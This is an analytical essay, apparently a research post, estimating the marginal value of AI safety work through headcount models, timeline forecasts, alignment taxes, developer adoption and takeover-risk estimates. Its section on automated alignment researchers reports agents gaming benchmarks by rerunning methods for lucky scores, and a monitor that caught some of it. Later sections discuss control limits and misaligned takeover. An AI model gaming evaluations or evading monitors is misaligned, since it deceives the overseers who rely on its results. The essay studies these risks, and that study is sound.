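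Every version needs the current size of the field, and the figure of 350 is out of date. A 2025 count of staff at organisations that focus on AI safety found about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy. The number of technical researchers had been growing by 21% a year. The count probably missed many people. An academic in the field objected that a lot of safety work happens in groups that don't call themselves safety groups. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the previous count, and asked whether the new count was too low by 50% to 100%.

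Other estimates are higher. In reply to a reader, Todd was fairly confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on all of the most important AI challenges, including the danger that a group uses AI to seize power.

The table reruns the logarithmic model for these sizes. The last column uses a square-root curve that also reaches 20 points at 100,000 people.

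| People already working | Microdooms from the next person: logarithmic, 20 points counted from the first researcher | Logarithmic, 20 points still to come | Square root, 20 points counted from the first researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 post) | 50 | 101 | 17 |
| 600 (technical staff, 2025) | 29 | 65 | 13 |
| 1,100 (all staff, 2025) | 16 | 40 | 10 |
| 3,000 ("a few thousand", 2026) | 6 | 19 | 6 |

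Under the post's own method, changing the workforce from 350 to 3,000 people lowers the value of a new career by a factor of more than eight. Most of the difference between the two headcounts comes from different rules about who counts, not from growth. The 20 points should change with those rules, since a broader workforce addresses a broader set of risks. In the linear model, starting from 3,000 people instead raises the value of each newcomer from 10 to 14 microdooms, but only because the 10 points are held fixed and shared among just 7,000 newcomers.

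Headcount is also a stand-in for all the effort ever spent, which is what Cotton-Barratt's derivation uses. After steady growth of 21% a year, a field of 600 people has accumulated roughly 3,000 researcher-years. One person's work for one year adds a three-thousandth to that total, so it takes about five years of work to add the six-hundredth that the headcount version assumes for a whole career. On the logarithmic model, growth at that rate lowers the risk by about 33 basis points each year it continues. If AI systems come to do much of the research, headcount will no longer measure effort.

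Newer calculators have the same sensitivity. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* combines AI risk, tractability and replaceability to estimate the value of one more early-career researcher. Its author warns that some of the numbers are probably wrong.

### The error of dividing by headcount

The forum table on the ethical value of an AI safety career originally divided the field's total impact by its headcount. In one of its scenarios, the alignment community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in worlds where AI would otherwise be misaligned. With 1,000 people in the field, that comes to 100 microdooms per person in those worlds.

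The commenter who objected to this suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of quality-adjusted cumulative effort, and thought that a doubling might cut the risk by a relative 5% to 10%. If the remaining risk in those worlds is 90% and the field would have to double from 1,000 people, the next person averts between 67 and 137 microdooms. The average of 100 is in the middle of this range, so dividing by headcount isn't always a large mistake, but in the microdoom post's logarithmic model it overstates the marginal effect nearly sixfold. The difference depends on how much is attributed to the earliest researchers, the part of the curve with the least evidence.

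The average can also be too low. In reply, another commenter doubted that anyone could write down a concrete curve for talent and thought returns might increase over some ranges. On this view, a brilliant researcher may have almost no chance of solving alignment alone, while a whole organisation has a real chance. A logarithmic rule that starts from the tiny probability and applies seven doublings wouldn't capture that difference. The objection is fair, but it makes the calculation harder and gives a newcomer no reason to think they will be the one who completes the group.

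Differences between people complicate this further. The career table's author argued that someone who doesn't yet know how good they will be should expect the mean contribution. That is right for a random entrant, but the mean should be taken over marginal contributions. The Pareto model's figure of 286 microdooms correctly averages across people, but it also averages across effort instead of measuring the effect of additional effort.

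### The logistic curve

A flat box has hard edges, and real beliefs about difficulty fade out gradually. If the logarithm of the difficulty instead follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the chance of success p after effort z satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(z / m)

Here m is the effort at which success is 50% likely, and k is larger for someone who is surer of the difficulty. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the gain in probability depends on the current probability of success, p. For a small step, that gain is about p × (1 − p) times the gain in log-odds.

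The rule used in the earlier comparison of baselines, that a project cuts the risk by a fixed relative amount, gives a very different answer. The table treats success on alignment as survival and leaves out other dangers.

| Chance of survival | Gain from 0.01 log-odds | Gain from a relative 1% cut in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 basis point | 1 basis point |
| 90% | 9 basis points | 10 basis points |
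| 50% | 25 basis points | 50 basis points |
| 10% | 9 basis points | 90 basis points |
| 1% | 1 basis point | 99 basis points |

The two rules give similar results when the risk is low. When it is high, research looks most valuable to the most pessimistic person under the relative rule, but nearly worthless to them under the logistic curve. On that curve, the same project adds 1 basis point to the probability that alignment succeeds, whether an optimist starts at 99% or a pessimist starts at 1%. The optimist thinks alignment would almost certainly go well without the project, while the pessimist thinks the problem is so much harder than anything the field can manage that a bit more effort hardly matters.

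If each doubling of the field adds 0.2 to the log-odds of success (an invented figure), the next person in a field of 1,100 averts about 66 microdooms when the probability of success is 50%, 24 when it is 10% or 90%, and fewer than 3 when it is 1% or 99%.

Some people who think the chance of survival is close to zero prefer to score projects in log-odds, often in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival then scores about one bit, the same as a project that raises the chance from 50% to 67%. Log-odds are useful for tracking progress that would round to zero in percentages and for ranking projects within a single problem, but they are a poor way to compare alignment with other causes, because the first project adds almost nothing to the probability of survival while the second adds 17 percentage points.

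Uncertainty about one's own pessimism matters a lot. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1% but gives a 10% probability that it is 50%. Research that adds 0.01 log-odds whichever is true raises their expected chance of survival by 3.4 basis points, and about three-quarters of that comes from the hopeful case. So even a pessimist has a reason to do work that would help if they are wrong. Pessimists reply that people who plan for the hopeful case tend to keep adding convenient assumptions until they are planning for a world they themselves think very improbable. Keeping the 10% in the calculation guards against that, provided the person also multiplies by the probability of each further assumption.

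### What people believe about the difficulty of alignment

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem alignment is, which affects the shape of the curve as well as its scale. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better intent-following, honesty, monitoring and alignment of multi-agent systems, rather than just one clever idea. This view treats alignment as many problems of varying difficulty, so it fits Cotton-Barratt's model of a field, with smooth and diminishing returns. It also makes computing power part of the effort z, so a count of people leaves out much of what the field spends.

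Others think alignment has a hard central problem that most current work doesn't address. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably Sequent, a new non-profit. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, Sequent's founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the theory group Timaeus. They are unsure whether alignment will be ready in time for superintelligence, and they don't expect the AI companies' empirical programmes to give confidence before training.

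If this is right, the single-problem model fits better. Progress would arrive in one step. As Cotton-Barratt warns, one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty, so solving the others would help very little. But the relevant effort would be much smaller, and each new person working on the hard part would contribute more.

Commenters on *PSA* disputed its premise. One researcher estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising more capable systems, on how training generalises and on reading a model's internal workings. The researcher thought it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help, but granted a real chance that such methods break down when AI capabilities grow very fast. Another commenter argued that experiments on aligning a superintelligence require someone to build one first, and that if the alignment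 fails there is no second attempt. Participants also debated, without agreeing, whether science usually advances by theory or by trial and error, citing general relativity, stealth aircraft and early nuclear reactors.

A model's estimate depends heavily on whether effort on today's systems counts towards the total for the final problem. Suppose 50 of 1,100 people work on the hard core of the problem (an invented split) and the logarithmic model's 20 points are available either way. If all the work transfers, any new person averts 16 microdooms. If only work on the core counts, a new person there averts 344 and a new person elsewhere averts none. Giving the two views equal odds yields an average of 180 microdooms for a new person on the core and 8 for one elsewhere. The 180 is probably too high, because people who think incremental work doesn't transfer usually also think the core is much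 harder, and on their view the 20 points would be smaller.

The most pessimistic group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has partly turned away from research. In its 2024 strategy MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, expected policy and communications to be a higher priority. Its pessimism implies that we are far out on the left tail of the logistic curve, where extra research raises the chance of survival very little. The same is true of policy work. If the chance of survival is 1%, a treaty that adds 0.01 log-odds raises it by only about 1 basis point, just as research adding 0.01 log-odds would. So pessimism can't by itself justify the change of priority. MIRI also has to believe that a dollar or a year spent on policy adds more log-odds than the same amount spent on research.

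## Whether results arrive in time

The returns curve has no dates in it. If researchers finish a correct method a year after someone deploys the dangerous system, it does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Modellers therefore treat the deadline as a random variable. They take a probability distribution over arrival dates and ask how much the project would help at each one:

Added chance of success = ∫ p(t) × g(t) dt

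Here p(t) is the probability density of the systems arriving at time t, and g(t) is how much the project raises the chance of success if they arrive then. The distribution should be conditional on the systems arriving eventually, because the baseline risk already includes the chance that they never do.

### Two arrival dates and a four-year project

In the invented example for the general identity, a project added 8 percentage points to the chance of a timely solution and lowered the total risk by 1 basis point. Suppose this project starts in January 2027 and takes four years, and the systems arrive in either January 2029 or January 2036. The project adds the 8 points only if it finishes before they arrive.

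If the two dates are equally likely, the project adds 4 points and removes half a basis point. If the early date has a 90% chance, it adds 0.8 points and removes a tenth of a basis point. But if half of the benefit is available after one year, the project adds 4.4 points even when the early date has a 90% chance.

The project might add nothing even in 2036, the late date, because another group might produce the same method in 2034. It would then have no value at either date.

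### Forecasts of the arrival date

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

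Their forecasts have moved quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

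Other forecasters are less sure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

Long forecasts are still common too. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for a first general AI system. Progress over the last 18 months counts somewhat against the long forecasts. Todd (2026),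 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred and that superforecasters had underestimated it most.

The table applies these forecasts to the four-year project, which removes 1 basis point if it certainly finishes in time.

| Forecast | Chance that the event comes after January 2031 | Reduction in risk |
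|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | below 35–65%, depending on the author | below 0.35–0.65 basis points |
| Halstead, August 2026: AI can replace a company's software engineers | about 36% | 0.36 basis points |
| Metaculus, July 2026: first general AI system | over 50% | over 0.5 basis points |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026: artificial general intelligence | over 50%, probably far over | up to 1 basis point |

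The second row interpolates between the 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 that Halstead gave in the AI Futures Project's August update. He has since shortened his forecast. The first row is only an upper limit because it uses the chance that the event comes after 2027.

If another group would have the same result by January 2035, the project helps only if the event comes in the four years before that. The probability of this is 16% under Halstead's August numbers, so the project removes 0.16 basis points. The experts' median of 2050 presumably leaves only a small probability for that period, so the project loses most of its value under long forecasts too. Someone who can't choose between the forecasts can average the reductions, weighting each by how much they trust the forecast. Using a single median date to count the project as either in time or too late would be a mistake.

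### When to do the work, and when to spend

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. Returns are roughly logarithmic, so one more unit of work is worth less where more people will eventually work on the problem. That gives

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (pₛ / pₗ) × (nₛ / nₗ) × (rₗ / rₛ)

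Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is the relevance of today's work to it, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline. He collected estimates of each ratio from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median ratios were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r, which made work on the "soon" scenario about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

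He also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work in proportion. The total effort then matters less than how much people have already done, and "later" work came out about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual estimates varied far more than these results. The product of the lowest estimates for the first model is 0.12, and the product of the highest is 153.

His "soon" period ended in 2035. Someone who now gives an 80% chance of arrival by then would replace the ratio of 0.22 with 4, and both models would favour "soon" work by factors of 60 and 12. The other ratios are just as dated, so these factors are only a rough guide.

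In a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, the philosopher Toby Ord considered what kind of work to do first. He argued that it is hard to foresee which work will be useful, which favours waiting. But setting a field's course, improving one's own skills and recruiting others pay off over many years, which favours doing them early. Work with serial depth, where each step depends on the last, also has to start early. Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade.

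A training programme that takes five years to produce researchers is of little use if transformative AI is two years away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans using existing techniques look most valuable on short timelines, while building an AI safety community in China looks better on long ones. Postponing work suited to long timelines can still have drawbacks. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that because nobody can predict the date precisely, the field as a whole should pursue a mix of work suited to different timelines.

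Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast a funder should spend. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI developers and savings that earn a return. Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, with diminishing returns, and both stocks lose value over time. Together they determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder maximises

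U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, p(t) is the arrival distribution, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. They solved for the best schedule numerically. These were the average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year:

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
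|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year. Shorter timelines always mean faster spending, but the effect of the problem's difficulty depends on how far away the deadline is. If the problem is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the S-curve before a near deadline, but can save and reach it later if the deadline is far away.

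Following the best schedule instead of a constant 4% a year raised U by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by only 1.6% in the hard case with a 2050 median. Another $400 million at the start raised U from 0.317 to 0.332, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points of discounted probability.

The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". He based the $4 billion on a total of $32.3 billion available to effective altruism. More than half of that total was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed within weeks. The model also leaves out research that others fund, which the authors consider its biggest weakness. A commenter on the forum version noticed that the heaviest spending began after the most likely arrival date and wondered whether that refuted the model.

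A rival model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even on short timelines, partly because its funder also values the money left over afterwards. Both models predate forecasts centred on 2027. Cook and Corlouer's shortest median timeline was eight years away when they wrote, so their 35% is probably too low for anyone who accepts the newest forecasts.

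### AI systems that do alignment research

Cook and Corlouer mostly ignored the possibility that AI would speed up safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested that possibility at Anthropic. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the model's scores and tried again.

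To guard against empty gains, the researchers kept the agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model, threw out methods that clearly damaged general ability, and hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every test in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

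For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures the people covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the humans. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their performance.

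Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and the humans earned $150. If agent labour becomes plentiful before the deadline, ordinary human research today may lose most of its value. By the rough count used earlier, the field has accumulated 3,000 researcher-years. If AI systems add the equivalent of another 30,000 before the deadline, a researcher-year is worth one-eleventh as much on the logarithmic curve, because it adds to a total of 33,000 instead of 3,000.

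Abundant AI labour could also make current human work more valuable. AI labour helps only if people can trust its results, and human work now could make it trustworthy. Suppose the extra labour would add 20 percentage points to the chance of success if it is trustworthy and nothing otherwise. A human project that raises the chance of trustworthiness by 1 percentage point would then add 0.2 points to the chance of success, and it would add more if the AI labour could achieve more.

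The right inference depends on the kind of research. The study supports the first inference for failures that someone can already measure. But the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark, so people who find new failures and build tests for them become more valuable. For problems where humans can't easily judge the answer, Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and others that an automated researcher's errors may pass unnoticed. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a lucky score. They add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about more capable agents.

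Work on trustworthiness also has an earlier deadline than other alignment research, since it has to be ready before companies hand their research over to AI. Lifland and colleagues expect this handover to become possible in 2027. They think companies are not on track to align the AI that would take over, and that using a misaligned AI to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. On their timeline, the four-year project would be too late for this purpose.

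### Work that more labour can't speed up

Suppose two years of the four-year project consist of steps that must be done in sequence, and extra researchers can share the rest of the work. Ten times the labour shortens the project to 2.2 years and a thousand times shortens it to just over two, so no number of extra researchers would finish it by January 2029.

AI researchers might also shorten the serial steps by thinking faster than people do, but that doesn't help much when the delay comes from waiting for an experiment. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each training run took half an hour, but they expect some harder failures to appear only when a system works for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The AI Futures Project's August update made a similar allowance for AI development. A quarter of Halstead's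 simulations set a minimum of six months for the step from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, in case the model had missed a serial bottleneck.

Cook and Corlouer's model includes a milder version of the limit. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress, so a budget spread over four years produces about 2.6 times as much progress as the same budget spent in one. They also tested what happens if research gets harder to divide as the field grows, and were surprised that the best spending rate rose. It also rose when research became easier to divide.

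Research whose steps must be done in order is therefore the strongest exception to the argument for waiting until AI labour is cheap. A two-year chain of experiments that starts a year before that labour arrives will finish a year sooner than one that starts when it arrives, however many AI researchers join later.

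## Whether developers adopt the result: the alignment tax

A method that works and arrives in time removes no risk if the developers of the dangerous systems don't use it. The adoption probability in the general identity is the probability that they do. It depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

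The idea of an alignment tax came from Yudkowsky, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, made it popular. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, a system loses all of its performance when it is aligned.

The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's distinction between two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Technical research mostly takes the second approach.

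### Performance, development and time

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

The performance tax is the ability a system loses through alignment. Leike suggested converting this loss into computing power. If an aligned model needs T% more computing at run time to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A company that has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. For a company that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%, but by his definition the tax is 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

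The alignment tax can be negative. OpenAI's evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Developers would have adopted this kind of training even if they didn't care about catastrophe, so its popularity is weak evidence that they will adopt methods that make their models less useful or more expensive.

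The development tax covers researchers' time, human feedback and computing for training. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of a more expensive model's budget. The time tax is the delay between training a model and aligning it well enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating this improvement, since at some point the existing techniques will stop working on more capable models.

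AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar division into performance, cost and date. It rates value learning, which means training advanced systems to have human values, as strong on performance and fairly cheap but slow to get working. The delay would be acceptable if AI gained power gradually through the economy, but a serious defect in a sudden race. Ranking methods by a single figure for the tax therefore requires an assumption about the situation in which developers will use them.

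The tax a developer can tolerate also depends on what the system is for. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He mentioned OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than its rivals and saw less adoption, though he acknowledged that other differences might explain this.

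Systems that do alignment research don't compete for customers, so they can bear a much higher tax. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. At the same tax, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers would cost $44 an hour instead of $4, still far less than the human participants cost. Leike added that the time tax still matters for these systems, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities.

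### Measured costs

Recent papers mostly measure the performance tax, which they define as a model's score on a general benchmark before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) states this definition formally. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares two small open models with an adjustable alignment setting at 0 and at 2.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, setting 0 → 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, setting 0 → 2 |
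|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge in Chinese) | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

Qwen lost a fifth of its mathematics score, a relative loss about five times as large as Llama's from the same method. The researchers called the decline in reasoning slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen. An alignment tax measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the tax on another.

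*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably sacrifice". It cites Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that larger safety gains came with larger losses of general ability. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since Leike also reported benchmark scores that rose after alignment training.

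Other methods make models slower to run. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a way to transfer safe behaviour between models while one of them is generating text, by mixing their predictions for the next word. On one graphics processor, four open models took 4.9 to 6.6 times as long to answer a set of harmful requests with the default setting. A budget setting kept about 80% of the safety gain and took about twice as long as normal. If running time is a fair stand-in for computing power, the tax is roughly 390–560% for the default setting and 100% for the budget setting. Both are far above the 10% that worried Leike.

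The method with the lowest alignment tax in these papers is applied much earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data on which a model first trains. The researchers report a marginal effect on general ability, and the method needs no new algorithm or architecture. They argue that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against developers' actual decisions.

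These numbers come from small models, and they mostly measure the tax of refusing harmful requests or following a reward signal. The tax that matters most for catastrophe is the tax of reliably preventing a highly capable system from hiding its goals, and nobody knows how large it is.

Few models of catastrophe risk use measured alignment taxes. In calculators built on the general identity, the user guesses how likely adoption is. In Carlsmith's tree, the tax is part of the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment. Cook and Corlouer model a funder's influence over developers but don't derive it from any method's tax.

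### Adoption as a comparison of two quantities

A developer adopts a method if the tax is no more than it is willing to pay:

Adoption probability = P(T ≤ W)

Here T is the tax and W is the highest tax the developer would accept. Both are uncertain. As an invented example, suppose W is log-uniform between 1% and 100%, like the difficulty of alignment in Cotton-Barratt's model.

| Tax | Adoption probability |
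|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 32% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% |

Each halving of the tax within this range adds 15 percentage points. *ALIGNBEAM*'s budget setting would have no takers among developers like these.

The table shows two ways research can reduce risk. The example project for the general identity raised the chance of a timely solution from 30% to 38%, which reduced catastrophe risk by 1 basis point. Its adoption probability was 25%, which here corresponds to an alignment tax of 32%.

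A different project might leave the chance of a solution at 30% but halve the alignment tax to 16%. Adoption would then rise from 25% to 40%, and the project would reduce catastrophe risk by about 2.3 basis points. A project would remove as much risk as the search for a solution if it cut the tax by only about a quarter, or if it had a 44% chance of halving the tax.

For small changes, the gain is proportional to

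a × Δs + s × Δa

where s is the chance that a solution exists in time and a is the adoption probability. Lowering the tax is worth little when a solution is very unlikely, because there will be nothing to adopt. It becomes more valuable as the chance of a solution rises. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved should care mostly about the price.

The smooth curve may be wrong, though. If competition makes every developer refuse any tax above 10%, halving the tax from 32% to 16% leaves adoption at zero, and halving it again to 8% raises adoption to 100%. Someone valuing the two halvings as separate projects would then give the first no credit, although the second depended on it.

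The tax may also rise as systems become more capable. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by the safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, defines a "maximum controllable AI" as the level beyond which the developer's safeguards either can no longer contain the system or are too burdensome for the useful work they allow. A method with a low tax on today's systems may therefore have a prohibitively high tax on the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

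### When one developer is enough

Several companies may be able to build dangerous systems. If five developers each adopt a method with probability 0.8, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five adopt is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With ten developers it is 0.11. For all five to adopt with probability 0.8, each would need to adopt with a probability of about 0.96.

Assuming that developers adopt independently is probably too pessimistic, because a law, a shared supplier or one frightening incident could affect all of them at once. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a law makes all five adopt, and that otherwise each independently has a 50% chance of adopting. Each developer's overall chance of adopting is still 80%, but the chance that all five adopt is 61%.

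If developers decide independently, the size of the alignment tax matters a lot because it affects all of them. Persuading one developer raises its probability of adopting the method from 0.8 to 0.9, and the probability that all five adopt it from 33% to 37%. Research that lowers the tax for everyone might raise each developer's probability to 0.9, and the joint probability to 59%. But lowering the tax doesn't help if developers use the savings to move faster.

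These calculations assume that a single developer that doesn't adopt the result is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each such developer instead has a 20% chance of causing one, the chance of no catastrophe is (1 − 0.2 × 0.2)⁵ = 0.96⁵, about 82%.

Whether everyone has to adopt also depends on how far ahead the leader is and what it can do with the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen consider four ways to prevent a misaligned superintelligence once the leading project has handed its work over to trusted AI systems:

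- If alignment is cheap enough, the leader shares it and competitors use it.
- The leader's systems stay ahead of all competitors.
- Regulation stops competitors or makes them use the expensive method.
- The leader sabotages them.

Sharing fails when the alignment tax is high, because competitors who are racing hard will not accept it. A high tax also slows the leader, who might then be overtaken.

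In a simple version, the leader adopts with probability 0.8, and h is the chance that its aligned systems can then hold off or control everyone else. If they can't, all four competitors have to adopt too:

P(safe) = 0.8 × [h + (1 − h) × c⁴]

where c is each competitor's adoption probability.

| Chance that the leader can hold off the others (h) | Competitors adopt with probability 0.8 | Competitors adopt with probability 0.5 |
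|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 56% | 43% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row with competitors at 0.8, raising the leader's adoption probability to 0.9 adds 7 percentage points. Doing the same for all four competitors adds 10. The leader is by far the most useful single developer to persuade, and when h is 100% it is the only one that matters. The formula leaves out the tax's effect on h. A leader that takes on a large tax is easier to overtake, which is another reason to prefer methods with a small tax.

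### Takeover risk under different levels of political will

Greenblatt and Larsen are also among the six authors of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026 and describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its Plan A is a slowdown that the United States and China verify together, and the other plans describe what might happen with less political will. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the authors' estimates. It is a weaker source than the originals because it appears on a consulting firm's website, Hamamoto wrote it with the help of AI, and he has already corrected several errors.

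Lifland's estimates assume that someone attempts each plan starting in early 2029. Hamamoto gives the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so the table shows the corresponding risk of takeover.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Lifland's takeover risk | Range of five authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown, with transparent research | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
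| B | The United States sabotages China's projects and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys time, without sabotage | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

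Greenblatt's estimates are lower. He puts the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D, and he gives the world a 28% chance of following Plan D. For Plan C, Halstead puts the risk at about a third, Lifland and Dean at about half, and Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70%. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote the roadmap for Plan C together, but their estimates of its takeover risk differ by about 50 percentage points. The roadmap describes takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan, which fits Larsen's estimate much better than Greenblatt's.

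These numbers allow a rough comparison between the value of adoption and the value of new methods. For simplicity, suppose only Plans D and C are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A campaign might move one percentage point of probability from D to C by making the leading company more willing to put resources into safety, or a research programme might cut the risk of takeover by a relative 1% under both plans.

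| | Greenblatt | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk of takeover | 35% | 69% |
| Reduction from moving 1 percentage point from D to C | 25 basis points | 15 basis points |
| Reduction from a relative 1% cut under both plans | 35 basis points | 69 basis points |
| Relative cut that equals the one-point move | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Greenblatt values a percentage point of political will about as much as new methods that remove 0.7% of the risk. Lifland puts the equivalent at 0.2%, because he expects Plan C to fail most of the time anyway. These estimates don't account for whether the political will or the methods would be easier to achieve.

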